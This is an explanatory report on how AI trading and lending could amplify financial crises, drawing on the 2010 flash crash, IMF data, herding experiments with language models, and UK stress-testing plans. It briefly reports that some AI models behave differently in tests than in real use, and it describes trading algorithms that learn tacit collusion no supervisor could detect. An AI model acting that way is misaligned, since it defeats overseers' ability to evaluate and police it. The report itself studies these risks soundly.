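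The damage had already spread to markets with fewer buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from small investors' orders, including "stop-loss" orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level. Stop-loss orders are a simple kind of risk limit, and as usual, they added sales to a falling market.

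CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, disputed that the big sale was to blame, noting that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the orders were being filled. This argument is weaker than it sounds because volume counts a contract each time it changes hands. A better comparison is with the supply of buyers willing to hold the contracts, which was tiny. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last available buy orders ahead of slower traders as prices fell.

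### What AI would add and what it would not

Faster trading would change a repeat of the quant funds' losses of August 2007 more than a repeat of the flash crash of May 2010. The 2007 losses built up over three days, which gave managers time to call their lenders and outside investors time to look for bargains. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to shrink crises that took days or weeks to minutes or hours. In the flash crash, programs were already trading far faster than people could follow, so AI could shorten a similar crash by less.

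AI would also make the causes of a fall harder to find. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the flash crash, although the selling program followed a rule that fits in one sentence. A neural network with billions of adjustable numbers has no such rule for investigators to read. In 2007, quant fund managers didn't know how many other funds held the same positions, but they could list the patterns they were trading on. A manager who relies on a complex AI model may not be able to do that. Adrian similarly argues that authorities would struggle to explain how such models behave under stress and to spot new risks.

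Third, AI could spread a fall to more markets. Both episodes began in markets that are normally very easy to trade in, and the most extreme prices in 2010 came where buyers were scarcer. Language models can read loan contracts and bond documents, which could make automated trading more practical in corporate bonds and other markets with few buyers. AI could also spread the trouble beyond trading. According to Danielsson, the departments that manage banks' cash are already among the largest users of AI in banking. If their systems all started hoarding cash, banks would call in loans and stop funding each other.

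That last route is the most serious for financial stability, because a halt in lending could bring down firms that had nothing to do with the original trades. A crash that reverses in half an hour may never become systemic. Kirilenko and colleagues think that flash crashes shake some traders' confidence but probably do little harm to the market's basic functions of directing money and sharing risk.

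Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to amplify the old causes of crises, such as excessive borrowing and mistrust between firms, and not to create new ones. Margin calls and the advantage of selling first also exist without AI. A crash can happen even when trading programs differ. Those in the May 2010 crash had different owners and purposes, but they reacted to one another's trades. Adrian expects future flash crashes to come more from many AI systems reacting in parallel than from coding errors. The 2010 crash was already closer to a parallel reaction than a coding error, because the selling program worked as its users had set it to.

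### How AI could make falls smaller

Under the same two formulas, AI could also calm markets. More varied models would lower r, and a drop from 0.5 to 0.1 would more than halve the combined order of 100 traders. Programs that buy when prices fall too far would lower k. Danielsson and Uthemann describe this as AI putting a floor under the market, with fast buyers able to stop a panic before it takes hold. The effect depends heavily on what users ask the programs to do, since agents that sell whenever prices fall would make the fall worse. In a simulation in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), 400 such agents deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

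Before 2007, quant funds bought shares that others were dumping, which supplied liquidity and probably made prices steadier, as Khandani and Lo point out. But the funds used borrowed money and had to stop when their losses grew. Having different models would not be enough to make AI traders reliable buyers in a falling market. They would be more reliable if they also had spare cash and lenders who could not force them to sell partway through.

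Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI trading to produce smaller price swings on most days and more extreme ones on rare occasions. If they are right, several calm years would be poor evidence that AI trading is safe. Calm can also add to the danger. Before 2007, for example, quant funds borrowed more, partly to make up for smaller profits in steadier markets.

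## What evidence is there that AI traders move together or amplify shocks?

There is still no direct evidence that AI traders have worsened a fall in a real market. Market data show that some AI-run funds trade unusually often and that prices now seem to absorb news faster. Experiments suggest that language models often act alike, which improves pricing when their information is right but badly damages it when their information is wrong. Results differ on how readily models copy one another, and most of the experiments use a single made-up asset.

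### What IMF staff found in market data

The IMF's main evidence comes from chapter 3 of its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, published almost two years before the call. IMF staff looked at exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade on an exchange like a company's. In an AI-driven ETF, AI chooses the holdings and periodically adjusts them to try to beat the market. These funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while a typical actively managed share ETF took much longer than a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile*, a blog post based on the chapter (Abbas, Cohen and colleagues, 2024).

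The staff tracked three such funds through the first half of 2020 to see whether they trade more under stress. All three traded more in March, when the pandemic hit markets. But the chart includes no ordinary funds for comparison, and investors of every kind had reasons to trade that month. It also shows gross turnover, which counts both purchases and sales, so a fund that bought shares from panicking sellers would look the same as one that sold its own.

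AI-driven ETFs were also tiny, together holding less than $1 billion, or under 0.003% of the value of the US stock market. Even if they had all sold everything in one afternoon, the sales would have been less than a quarter as large as the big futures sale in the May 2010 flash crash.

The third piece of evidence comes from the minutes of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate meetings, which take people a while to read. The staff picked releases after which the S&P 500 moved by more than 0.2% within 15 minutes, and checked how much of that move had happened after 15, 30 and 45 seconds. Before 2017, the early move seemed unrelated to the 15-minute move. Since then, the two have more often gone in the same direction, as one would expect if programs were reading the minutes within seconds.

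This test has only 15 releases on each side of the split. If the first reaction were a coin toss, it would still match the later direction in ten or more of 15 cases about 15% of the time. The choice of 2017 is also odd, because researchers published the design behind today's large language models that year, but traders had no capable ones until later. Faster computers and older text-reading programs could have produced the same pattern. Since the test doesn't show prices overshooting, a quick move in the right direction is mostly a good thing.

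The turnover figures are probably the basis for Adrian's July remark about fast-moving AI-based funds, although he named no study. He also described such funds as "amplifying swings when many models respond to similar signals", but the chapter doesn't show this. The staff measured how often the funds traded, but not whether they made the same trades or how those trades affected prices. Adrian also didn't say how large the funds are now, though their size matters as much as their speed. At under $1 billion they could hardly move the market, but at a hundred times that size they might.

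### Contrary findings in the same chapter

A footnote in the chapter cites a 2022 study by Chen and Ren, which found that AI-powered mutual funds did better than funds run by people, partly because the AI-powered funds traded less. Rapid trading may therefore be limited to a few small ETFs rather than typical of AI-run funds.

The staff also examined five-minute price changes in 235 American shares from 2007 to 2024, separating smooth movements from sudden jumps. Isolated jumps, when one share jumps but the overall market does not, have become rarer. They are more common when a share is hard to trade, so the IMF thinks algorithmic trading may have reduced them by improving liquidity, and that AI could continue the trend. This is good news for ordinary days, but it doesn't show much about herding, because if AI traders all sold together, many shares would fall at once, and a count of isolated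 jumps excludes such falls.

But the IMF also sees signs in other data in the chapter that algorithmic traders supply less liquidity under stress. High-frequency traders constantly place and cancel orders. When investors expect bigger price swings, cancellations per completed trade drop sharply, and orders that hide their size from other traders become more common. The data cover all kinds of algorithms, but market participants told IMF staff that AI-driven ones are subject to the same loss limits and shutdown rules.

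The staff received detailed answers from 27 firms and other participants. Most were uncomfortable with AI that designs and executes trades without human oversight. The participants named herding and market concentration among the main risks if adoption continued. The IMF described radically new AI strategies as "mostly speculative" and judged that the risks to financial stability appeared contained. That was before AI agents became common, although the 2026 UK survey suggests that very few firms give them much freedom even now.

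### Do language models follow the crowd?

Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested directly whether AI traders move together. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, they repeated a classic herding experiment with language models as the traders. The original experiment, published by Cipriani and Guarino in 2009, used 32 finance professionals, so the models' choices can be compared with theirs. Herding here means ignoring private information to do what the majority has done, which is a narrower meaning than the term has elsewhere in the debate.

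The traders deal in one asset, which starts at a price of 50 and turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader can see all earlier trades and gets a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70% of the time. Before seeing the signal, each trader has to state what trade it would make if the signal were good and if it were bad, which reveals any trader that would do the same thing either way. One trader's order then goes through, and a market maker, the dealer who sets the price, adjusts the price in response. A session lasts eight rounds.

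In the first version of the experiment, traders never have a financial reason to copy others, because the price already reflects everything earlier trades have revealed. After one purchase, the market maker concludes that the buyer probably had a good signal and raises the price to 70. If the next trader also has a good signal, the asset is worth about 84 on average, so the trader should buy. A bad signal would cancel out the first trader's good one, returning the value to 50, so the trader should sell.

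In the second version, there is only a 15% chance that any news exists. When it does, the traders with signals know, but the market maker doesn't and so changes the price too slowly. Copying earlier traders can then be profitable. In one session, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had stayed out, yet the price was only 62. A trader who used this history correctly would value the asset at 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, and would buy in both cases. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 used only its own signal, valued the asset at 70 with a good one and 30 with a bad one, and would have sold on the bad one.

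The table shows the share of each kind of decision in the March 2026 revision of Hansen and Lee (2026), averaged over four language models. For the last column, the researchers told the models when following the crowd would be the profitable choice.

| Decision | People, version 1 | Models, version 1 | People, version 2 | Models, version 2 | Models with guidance, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
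| Followed the signal, good or bad | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Followed one signal, stayed out on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% | 22% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% | 59% |
| *of which with the crowd* | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Stayed out whatever the signal | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |

Without guidance, the models never followed the crowd. When they ignored their signals in the first version, they traded against the majority. But the professionals rarely herded either, doing so in only 5% or 6% of decisions, figures that Hansen and Lee had to estimate by simulation. The models also differed widely from one another, which the average doesn't show. In the first version, two of the four followed both signals less often than the professionals did, mostly because they didn't trade on one of them.

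The last column is more worrying. Once the models were told when herding was profitable, they herded in almost half of their decisions, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to about 15 units of the experiment's currency. Their earlier tendency not to herd was therefore partly a costly mistake, which trading firms would want to correct. Hansen and Lee point out that this would be difficult outside the laboratory, where nobody can tell a model in advance when the crowd is right.

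They then simulated 1,000 markets in which traders behaved like the guided models. After 100 rounds, the price was within 0.13 of the true value in at least three-quarters of the markets. In the worst market, it was off by 99.99, almost the largest error possible, because the first few traders had misleading signals and the rest followed them. This fits Danielsson and Uthemann's expectation that markets will usually be calm, with rare extremes.

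The way signals were presented could also lead the models to make mistakes. When a red signal meant good news and a green one bad news, the share of decisions that followed both signals fell from 99% to 51%. A quarter of all decisions were exactly backwards, all of them made by an older model, Claude 3.5. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four, performed well, so this weakness may fade as models improve.

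Haoyang Liu raises a more basic objection in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a set of conference comments on the study. Almost everything an AI system can read is public, so it is unclear what would count as its private signal in a real market. This limits how far the result can reassure a supervisor, because models that all sell on the same headline can push the price down without copying one another. Liu also asks whether human behaviour has changed since the original experiment, and whether the finance professionals who help train AI models might have taught them not to herd.

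Another experiment seems to contradict Hansen and Lee. Researchers at the University of Konstanz had AI agents choose repeatedly between two equally good options, knowing only what other agents were choosing. Agents based on all ten language models tended to follow the majority, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, and with some models as many as 1,000 agents could agree. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* cautioned that the agents had no correct answer to find, no reward and no private information. The set-up was therefore very different from a market.

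Both results can be true. Models may rely on their own information when it is clear and follow the crowd when they have no other information. Traders in a panic fall in between, because they still have information but trust it less. The most important question for financial stability is therefore whether models follow the crowd more under stress, and no experiment has tested this, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026).

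### Markets full of language models

Models can also trade alike without copying. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each order that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then compared what was left. The remaining parts were strongly related, and the figures imply an average correlation of about 0.5, far above the 0.1 that tripled the combined order of 100 traders in the earlier calculation. The correlation between single orders is probably lower, because the researchers averaged five answers from each model, which smooths out random differences.

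More capable models were more alike, and it made no significant difference whether the same company had built them. If that holds up, firms could buy from different suppliers and still make similar trades. But the evidence is thin because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model could change the result considerably.

Ross and colleagues also built a simulated market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were language models and the rest traded at random. When the models had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as their share of traders grew, and with only models trading it was off by 1.3 to 2.1 on average.

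The researchers then had all the models read eight false comments in every round, claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high and telling them to trade on a lower figure. With only language models in the market, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the error in a market of random traders. The share of orders that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100% with neutral commentary to 68% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three.

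Those multiples are probably close to a worst case, because every model was given the same false information in every round, and no trader had both the correct information and the money to bet against it. In a real market, a fund that trusted the original figure could profit by buying from the misled models. But false reports can reach many trading desks at once, and the experiment suggests that using a more capable model doesn't protect against them. Song's *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* similarly links herding to agents that look up the same information before they act.

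False news isn't necessary for a bubble, either. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 language models in a market where six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so its true value is 3/0.05 = 60. The forecasts themselves set the price:

price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05

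Subtracting 60 from both sides gives:

price − 60 = (average forecast − 60)/1.05

If the agents' average forecast is 40 too high, the price ends up about 38 too high, so their forecast seems almost right. The price returns to 60 only slowly, and agents who expect rises to continue can push it up instead.

With some models, prices settled at 60, while others produced bubbles, which the researchers defined as prices above 300 for at least three periods. When models were mixed, the same set-up could be stable in one run and produce repeated bubbles in another, even if only a minority of the agents were prone to bubbles. Some advanced models that stayed near the true value in single-model markets started following trends when other agents did. This could earn them more but could also make prices swing further.

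Earlier work was more reassuring. According to Hansen and Lee, the agents in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) kept prices near the true value. Saxena and colleagues think such results may reflect a lack of variety among the agents in earlier experiments. If so, a wider range of models may not make markets safer. Variety makes it less likely that all traders sell at once, but it can also bring in trend-followers, whom the others can then profit from imitating.

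### Algorithms that learn to collude or manipulate

Other simulations use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and repeats those that earn the most. Hansen and Lee cite a study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, which found that these trading algorithms can learn to coordinate their trades and earn more than they would by competing. The IMF calls this tacit collusion because it needs no agreement between the parties.

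Suppose two trading algorithms both have information that a share is underpriced. If both buy as much as they can, the price rises immediately and little profit is left, so each can earn more if both buy slowly. After thousands of rounds, each may have learned that buying slowly is more profitable as long as the other does the same, although nobody programmed them to cooperate. A supervisor could not detect this by looking for messages between the firms, because there would be none.

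Colluding algorithms don't necessarily amplify a crash, and on calm days they might trade less than competing algorithms would. The IMF worries that collusion could leave a few winners in control of a market, which could make it more vulnerable to a bad shock. These simulations don't show how often algorithms collude on real exchanges.

Fan, Pelger and Yu simulated a market in which one algorithm had better information than the rest. It held an eighth of the market's buying power, and between one and twelve less informed algorithms shared the remainder and learned from other traders' actions. With only two less informed algorithms, the informed one was most likely to start a trend that the others continued, creating a small bubble. As the number of less informed algorithms grew, the price became harder to manipulate and moved closer to the true value.

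This is partly because each follower controls about 44% of the buying power when there are two, but only about 7% when there are twelve, so misleading one of two moves the market much more. Large share markets have far more than twelve traders, so the danger is probably greater in assets with few active buyers. The IMF cited the study before it was published, and Pelger was an outside adviser on the chapter.

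### What data would decide the matter

Experiments can separate herding from a shared reaction to news because researchers know what information each trader had, which is rarely possible with market data. But the language-model experiments leave out much of what turns losses into crises, especially lenders who can demand their money back. The models tested also become outdated quickly. Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.5 and 3.7, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro, which are all several generations old. Their results justify examining AI trading closely, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much further it would push prices down.

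The best market evidence would be records of every order by account, like those Kirilenko and colleagues used to study the flash crash, labeled to show which accounts let AI choose trades and which model they use. Researchers could then check whether AI-run accounts trade more alike than others after the same news, and whether the similarity grows when prices fall sharply. They would also need to see which accounts were buying in the worst minutes. If AI-run accounts were supplying liquidity while others withdrew, the IMF's concern would look much weaker.

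In 2024 the IMF recommended that authorities give each large trader a unique identifier and collect information on its activity through brokers. That information would provide part of such a dataset, but authorities would still have to ask which models the traders use.

Hansen and Lee cite a 2025 study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who used ChatGPT outages to show that investors rely on it enough to affect trading and market outcomes. Researchers could use the same method to test whether trades become less alike when a popular model goes down. They could also study model updates. If many accounts that use one model change their positions on the day its developer updates it, and other accounts don't, the model is the likely cause.

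Researchers could run the missing stress experiment by repeating Hansen and Lee's test with current models, cutting the accuracy of the private signal from 70% to, say, 55%, and adding losses and margin calls. Running language models costs little compared with paying finance professionals. If the models began to follow the crowd as their own information got worse, the finding that they herd less than people would no longer apply to periods of market stress.

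## Would stress tests, trading halts and model checks catch a failure of AI trading or lending?

Ordinary bank stress tests could catch much of the damage from bad AI lending, because loan losses build up over months. But the tests would miss most of what worries the IMF about AI trading. Trading halts can slow a crash on an exchange but do much less elsewhere. Model checks usually cover one firm at a time, so ten banks could all pass and still make the same mistake at the same time.

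### What an ordinary stress test measures

In an ordinary stress test, the central bank describes an imaginary recession, with paths for unemployment, house prices and interest rates over several years. Each bank estimates its losses and profits, and the central bank compares each bank's remaining capital with a minimum. Suppose a bank has £14 billion of capital and £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier loans more heavily. Its capital ratio is 14%. If it loses £5 billion on loans in the scenario and earns £2 billion elsewhere, the ratio drops to 11%, and the bank passes if the minimum is 7%. The Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* gives such results for each bank.

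A stress test that works in quarterly steps would miss the flash crash of May 2010, which was over in 36 minutes. The speed of selling can determine whether a market keeps working. In autumn 2022, British pension funds and insurers sold government bonds (gilts) so quickly that the Bank of England had to intervene. After war broke out in the Middle East in 2026, hedge funds sold about twice as many gilts, but over a month instead of a week, and the market kept working, according to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026). That was roughly half the weekly pace of 2022. Another difference was that some hedge funds were buying in 2026 while others sold.

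The usual test also assesses each bank separately. If ten banks each plan to raise £2 billion by selling the same type of bond, each plan may look reasonable, but buyers would have to absorb £20 billion. The scenario fixes the bond's price in advance, so these sales don't lower it in the test. Trading programs react to every new price, including those their own orders caused. Adrian asked in July for stress tests that capture the speed, scale and interactions of AI-based decisions, all of which ordinary tests capture poorly.

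### A test in which firms react to one another

The nearest working example is the Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario. The Bank gives banks, insurers and funds the same shock, collects their planned responses, then runs further rounds in which they can react to each other's responses. In *Agents of change*, a speech at the Sintra conference, Breeden (2026) said that AI makes this kind of exercise more important and should transform how central banks do it.

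The Bank has used the method only twice. After the first exercise, it began exploring changes to the market in which investors borrow against gilts. The second, due to end in 2027, examines how a severe global downturn would affect lending through private markets, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

This method captures scale and interaction, but not speed, because people need time to work out their answers. A manager may also be wrong about what a complex trading model would do. With AI trading, however, firms could run the model instead of asking the manager. A test might work as follows:

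1. Firms connect copies of their trading systems to a simulated market, where all the systems receive the same invented news.
2. The organiser adds up their orders every simulated second, calculates the new price and sends it back.
3. The systems respond to that price, to their own losses and to demands for cash from lenders.
4. The organiser repeats the run hundreds of times, because an AI model can respond differently to the same input.

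A stress test that ran each AI trading system alone and then all of them together would show how much of a fall in prices came from their interaction. But firms would be reluctant to share their most valuable strategies, and the organiser would have to guess how much each sale moves the price. Breeden also pointed to evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use.

Central banks have started testing AI trading on a small scale. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a simulated market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will compare portfolio managers based on large language models with others that follow fixed rules, to learn what makes managers' decisions more alike. The project should help explain herding. It will be less useful for judging how quickly a real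 market could fall, because its agents are not firms' own systems and dividing money between assets is slower than high-frequency trading.

### What British MPs asked for

On 20 January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises financial policy, called on the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. The committee wanted the tests to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems, and criticised the regulators' "wait and see" approach, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). Neither regulator was running AI-specific market or cyber tests at the time, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026).

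The committee published replies from the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA on 16 April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). In the Bank's reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Breeden rejected the "wait and see" label and agreed that stress tests are valuable. She listed work on economic scenarios, cyber tests and simulations of herding, but did not commit the Bank to a date for testing AI trading at real firms.

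Press reports have since helped clarify the Bank's plans. In March, Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) covered its thinking on loan defaults, and in November, Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) described its cyber plans.

| Exercise | What it covers on AI | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bank stress test | An AI shock to the economy that leads many households and companies to default | Under consideration in March 2026 |
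| System-wide scenario on private markets | A fall in the value of AI companies and a setback to AI development, as part of a deep recession | Under way, due to end in 2027 |
| Next system-wide scenario | Turmoil caused by AI is one option | Undecided in October 2026 |
| Project Logos | Similar behaviour among AI portfolio managers | Launched in June 2026 |
| Cyber and operational resilience test | Disruption involving the most capable AI models | Planned for 2027 |

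Only Project Logos deals with AI as a trader, and it doesn't involve any real firm's system. The committee has got more of what it wanted on cyber risk than on markets. The Bank can fairly answer that few firms let AI agents trade on their own yet. But a test that starts after agents have become common could produce results too late to be much use. The private-markets exercise, for example, was already running in July 2026 and won't finish until 2027.

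### Circuit breakers, kill switches and margin

A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move too far. American exchanges normally stop share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, do so again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. When forced sales trigger more forced sales every 30 seconds, a 15-minute pause gives investors with cash time to look for bargains and companies time to correct false news. The pause doesn't remove the cause of the sales, because a fund that owes its lender cash still has to sell when trading resumes.

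The threat of a halt can also make people sell sooner. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, after it closed the market early on two of the first four trading days. AI programs could calculate how close a halt is and try to sell before it happens, perhaps faster than people did in 2016.

A kill switch turns off a particular trading system. In February, a group of firms, academics and officials that advises British regulators discussed whether AI agents could act too fast for kill switches and circuit breakers, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Members also worried that switching off one system might block payments elsewhere. Some doubted that AI posed new risks compared with older trading algorithms, while others pointed to AI's scale and less predictable output.

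Breeden has raised the idea of a market-wide equivalent, which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A measure that applied only to AI systems would work well if they were doing most of the selling, but it would deepen the fall if they were the main buyers. Authorities would need to know within minutes whether AI systems were mainly buying or selling, and they don't yet collect the data to tell.

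Margin rules work before a crash as well as during one. Futures traders have to deposit collateral, called initial margin, and pay any losses in cash, usually every day. This limits how much a fund can bet with little money of its own, but it can also force sales. Suppose a fund has deposited a 5% margin, or $5 million, on a $100 million position. Prices then fall 3%, and the clearing house doubles the margin to 10% because the market has become more volatile. The fund owes $3 million for its loss and $4.7 million to raise its deposit to 10% of the remaining $97 million, so it has to find $7.7 million, perhaps by the next morning.

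Clearing houses often base margins partly on recent price swings. If AI makes most days calmer and a few days much wilder, as Danielsson and Uthemann expect, margins could be low before a crash and jump during it. A minimum margin based on past crises would reduce the jump, though it would make trading more expensive on ordinary days.

### Markets without a central exchange

In his Sintra speech, Adrian warned that fast, automated trading may spread from exchanges to private and over-the-counter markets, where buyers and sellers deal directly. He said that circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective there. An exchange can halt trading in a share because it controls the orders that pass through it, but corporate bonds trade through many dealers and platforms, and no single operator can stop them all. A circuit breaker also needs an up-to-date price to trigger it, which many private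 loans lack because they may go months without a sale.

Margin rules apply more widely than trading halts. Since the 2008 crisis, regulators have required large firms to exchange margin on many over-the-counter derivatives, but an investor who buys a private loan outright posts no margin.

A flash crash is unlikely in loans that take weeks to sell. Private funds can also limit withdrawals, and the Bank of England reported in July that some had done so. These limits spare a fund from selling loans cheaply, although investors who can't get their money out may sell shares or bonds instead. Adrian's warning therefore matters most if AI makes such slow-trading assets much quicker to trade before anyone has built a way to pause the trading.

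### How AI-supported lending works

A lender's model compares an applicant's income, debts and payment history with the records of past borrowers to estimate the probability of default. The lender can turn this into an expected loss:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost in a default × size of the loan

A £10,000 loan with a 2% chance of default has an expected loss of £100 if the lender would lose half the money in a default. The lender has to charge enough interest to cover that loss, and it rejects applicants whose risk is above its limit.

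Banks told the IMF that generative AI lets their loan officers do more, and Adrian thinks it could reveal lending opportunities that earlier models missed. For example, a bank might lend to a shop owner who has steady card sales but no credit history. However, the bank may know very little about how such borrowers cope in a recession.

An AI agent that grants and monitors loans could also change their terms later. Adrian added that agents might alter the decision process itself, so a bank could test one process in January and be using another by June. Few firms give agents that much freedom. Business Quarter reported that in the October 2026 UK survey, 46% of firms that answered in full had agents that could act within defined limits, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. These figures cover all tasks, so the shares for lending are probably lower.

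Lending agents could also make banks withdraw credit at the same time. A bank that reviews overdrafts once a year might not notice for months that a company is struggling, but an agent could cut the company's overdraft the day a big customer pays late. This would protect a single bank, but if every bank's agent did the same in a downturn, companies that could have survived would run out of cash, and defaults would rise. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has warned that autonomous systems could also make deposits move faster, which would give banks less time to find other funding. It noted that such problems could arise even if each system did what its owner intended.

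### Why a good model can fail in a recession

Suppose a bank checks its model on 10,000 loans that it left out of the training data. The model predicts 200 defaults, close to the 195 that occur. But all the borrowers lived through the same few years of low unemployment, so the check doesn't show how well the model would predict defaults when unemployment is high.

If defaults were independent, their number would have a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 14. A total of 600 would then be almost 29 standard deviations above the forecast, which is practically impossible. But in a recession many people lose their jobs at the same time, and 600 defaults might be an ordinary bad result. Some borrowers also turn to savings or credit cards to keep up their payments for months, so a clean payment record becomes a weaker sign of safety.

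Now suppose ten banks use the same model, and each has lent £10 billion. The model predicts that 2% of the loans will default, and the banks lose half of each defaulted loan. If 6% default instead, the sums for each bank are:

- **Expected loss:** £10 billion × 2% × 50% = £100 million
- **Actual loss:** £10 billion × 6% × 50% = £300 million

Each of the ten banks takes the extra £200 million loss at the same time. If each started with £800 million of capital, equal to 8% of its loans, and interest payments cover only the expected loss, its capital falls to £600 million. At 8%, that supports £7.5 billion of loans. To get back to 8% without raising money, each bank would have to cut its lending by about a quarter, or £25 billion across the ten. If only one bank had made the mistake, the other nine could have replaced the £2.5 billion it cut by each increasing their lending by less than 3%.

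Capital buffers are meant to absorb unexpected losses like this one. The UK's countercyclical buffer, which the authorities can release in a downturn, was 2% of risk-weighted assets in July 2026. If the loans in the example had a 100% risk weight, a 2% buffer would be £200 million, the same as the unexpected loss. The error alone should therefore not cause a crisis, though a deeper recession could, especially if the banks had other losses.

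AI would be to blame for only part of the £200 million. Defaults rise in a recession whatever model a bank uses, and a simple scorecard built on data from the same good years would also have underestimated them. The part due to AI is the extra loss on loans that a more cautious method would have refused or priced higher. Sharing one model makes it more likely that all ten banks hold such loans.

A stress test could catch this weakness, since it imposes a recession on the loan book. But if each bank uses the shared model to estimate defaults, all ten will underestimate their losses by a similar amount, and a supervisor who compares them will see no outlier. Using default rates from past recessions or from the supervisor's own model would avoid this problem, though neither would be a perfect guide to new kinds of borrowers. Adrian says the real test of AI-driven lending will come over a full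 economic cycle.

### The explainability problem

A bank that uses a simple scorecard can tell a rejected applicant that they lost 40 points for a low income and 60 for a missed payment. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of inputs, so that the effect of income depends on the applicant's spending and the age of the account. Adrian called loan decisions by AI agents "a little bit black box", according to Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026).

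Analysts can change one input at a time and see how an applicant's score moves. This gives a local explanation, which covers one decision and is mostly what the applicant needs. For financial stability, a global explanation of how the model behaves overall matters more, because a supervisor wants to know how it would treat all borrowers if unemployment doubled. Language models can also write out their reasoning, and one member of the British advisory group thought this could help in assessing how decisions evolve. However, a plausible written reason may not be what produced the decision.

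Adrian wants supervisors to understand enough to judge a firm's governance and risk controls, and whether its models are fair and robust. He doesn't ask for every technical detail of every model to be transparent. Perfect explainability would not have prevented the ten banks' losses, because a scorecard that anyone could read might also have predicted 2%. But explainability would have helped a sceptical reviewer notice that nothing in the model reflected unemployment.

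### Model-risk rules

Most model-risk rules ask banks to keep a list of their models, rank them by importance, have people who didn't build them test them, and monitor them in use. The details differ:

- **UK.** The Prudential Regulation Authority issued principles for banks in 2023, known as SS1/23. They apply to any technology but include points relevant to AI. In October 2025 it discussed explainability, independent checks and overfitting (when a model learns quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere) with the chief risk officers of some of the largest firms.
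- **US.** The Federal Reserve and the regulator of national banks set the pattern in 2011 with guidance called SR 11-7, which stressed "effective challenge" by independent experts. Federal law also requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons.
- **EU.** Banks need a supervisor's approval to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The ECB added machine learning to its guide on these models in 2025. The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, but this category doesn't include loans to companies.
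- **Asia.** Japan's financial regulator published model-risk principles for its largest banks in 2021. Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk for all types of financial firms in November 2025.

Some of the lenders and traders that worry the IMF fall outside these rules. The British principles, for example, apply to banks, so they don't cover a hedge fund's trading model or a private credit fund's lending model. The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices for responsible AI adoption cover governance, testing and incidents, but are not binding either.

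### Are the existing rules enough?

The FCA has argued that its rules are flexible enough for AI. Its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, could steer them away from AI that discriminates against vulnerable people, according to Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*. The Bank of England made a similar argument in April, when Breeden wrote that many respondents to a 2022 consultation saw no regulatory barriers to safe adoption. Those responses are better evidence that new obstacles are unnecessary than that the present rules are safe, because firms have an interest in light regulation. A stronger argument for relying on existing rules is that new ones written for today's models could soon be out of date.

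The Treasury Committee objected that firms get little practical clarity about how general rules apply to AI. It asked the FCA for guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and on how much senior managers must understand about the systems they oversee. Such guidance could help a bank decide who is responsible for an AI agent's loan decisions, without a new law.

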